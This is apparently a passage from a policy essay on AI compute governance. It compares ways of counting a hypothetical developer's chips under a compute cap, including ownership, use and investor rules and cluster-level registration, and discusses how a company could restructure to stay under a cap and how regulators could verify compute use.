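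A use rule requires figures from every cloud provider, and nobody knows how accurate those figures would be if a customer or provider had a strong reason to falsify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes this point about the provider reports that Executive Order 14110 envisaged. To check the quantity of compute used, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest putting electricity meters on the power units that feed each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals. The meters would give an independent estimate of chip-hours, the unit providers bill in. If A reported 600,000 chips for D and 500,000 idle, and the meters showed the idle ones running at full load, the regulator would know that A's report was wrong, but not who was using those chips.

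In return, a use rule puts hardly any innocent companies over the cap. A weather service or a drug company, for example, would have to rent half a million H100e to reach it, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2024.

The 10 percent rule requires much more information for a modest gain. D has to report the chips of every company in which it holds at least 10 percent of the shares, although a shareholder of that size may have no right to that information. The rule also counts the same chips in several companies' totals. If two other companies own 30 and 25 percent of the venture, its 100,000 chips count as 300,000 across the three totals. A carmaker with 12 percent of three AI startups, each with 200,000 chips, would be over the cap even if it ran no jobs itself.

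The investor rule catches far more innocent companies than any other rule. A ten-person startup with 50 chips of its own would have a total of 3,000,050 from the day it sold A a tenth of its shares. If A backed five such startups, its fleet would count as 15 million chips across their totals.

| Rule | Chips D uses that it can keep out of the count | What the regulator must know | Who is over the cap without a large AI program |
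|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 850,000 | Who bought each chip | Cloud companies, financing vehicles |
| Title + majority-owned | 850,000 | Also who owns more than half of each buyer | The same, and their parents |
| Use + majority-owned | None | Every customer's rentals, and its majority owners | Very few |
| Use + stakes of 10% or more | None | Also every stake of 10 percent or more | Investors in several AI companies |
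| The same + investor's chips | None | Also the fleets of all such investors | Most startups with a cloud investor |

The 10 percent rule adds 100,000 chips to D's total, but it also counts many companies that have no power over each other. For this developer, at least, a use rule that includes majority-owned companies gives most of the benefit, and replacing the 50 percent line with a control test would tighten that rule with less of this overcounting.

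### Counting clusters instead of holders

All five rules depend on knowing who owns, rents and invests in what. Some proposals avoid this by regulating clusters rather than the companies behind them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, whoever holds it. Applied to a compute limit, this would mean every cluster had to register, no cluster could exceed a set size, and regulators would not add up any company's total.

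D could not avoid this rule through legal restructuring. Selling shares in the subsidiary doesn't move any machines, and neither does leasing chips back from an investor. A front company wouldn't help either, because the register doesn't depend on names. Each chip sits in one building, so it is counted only once. A secret government program spread among contractors would face the same size limit as D. Enforcement is simpler too, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. New chips are fairly easy to track into registered buildings, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and one, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic.

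Inspectors would still have to find the clusters. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e the chillers resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. How much these small sites matter depends on what developers can do with them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can train large models across many locations with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that the rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

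Now suppose the law limits each cluster to 20,000 H100e and treats clusters that work together over a network as one. D divides its 850,000 chips into 43 registered clusters in different buildings, most of them rented, and runs separate jobs on each. Every cluster is legal. A rival with a single cluster of 25,000 H100e breaks the law, although D has 34 times as much compute.

The limit constrains D's largest training runs, as cluster rules are meant to, but it constrains D's research much less. Barnett collected 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate the hardware needed to develop each. About half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. If the trend in his data continues, the median improvement will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. D could run 850 experiments of that size at once,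 each fitting easily inside a single cluster.

These figures leave out failed experiments and work at closed labs, so real research programs use more compute than the papers record. Barnett takes the results as evidence that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which also weakens the case for a cap on D's total. But he measured the size of successful experiments, not how many a lab could run in parallel. An aggregate cap limits that number, while a cluster limit doesn't. At 500,000 H100e, D could run 500 such experiments at once instead of 850.

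People who favor cluster limits have two replies. One is to limit the number of chips in the world, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. That would make compute scarcer for everybody, but D could still outbid its rivals for it. The other is to monitor what the chips are used for. If inspectors could recognize automated AI research and stop it in every registered cluster, it wouldn't matter that all 43 belonged to the same program.

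The second reply is good if the monitoring works. Harack and colleagues think rules about data center computation can't be verified today, but that a few years of serious effort could change that. Baker and colleagues describe one method, which records samples of the traffic between machines and checks them against the developer's declared code. They call the checking step an unsolved problem. Even if it were solved, an inspector would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research, which is harder than counting chips and requires seeing far more of D's secrets.

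Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reach a similar view of hardware that can connect only to a fixed number of other chips, a restriction closely related to the cluster limit. They warn that developers could get around it with disconnected clusters, and that this would be hard to detect without linking records of compute use across sites and over time. They would use such limits only together with a mechanism that tracks or limits total compute. The BIS remote access rule raises a related difficulty. It measures compute at a data center or a linked group of them, but operators still have to work out who the customer is. The questions for operators listed in Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) include who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

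Whether to apply a limit to clusters or to holders depends largely on its purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so it matters little to them which company runs a forbidden job. A cap on total compute is supposed to limit how far any one developer can get ahead, and a regulator can't enforce it without knowing which clusters each developer uses.

A register of clusters would supply most of the data for such a cap if each entry also named the user. D's 43 entries would add up to 850,000. D could still name front companies as the users of some clusters, but it would have to disguise 18 full clusters for its total to appear within the limit.
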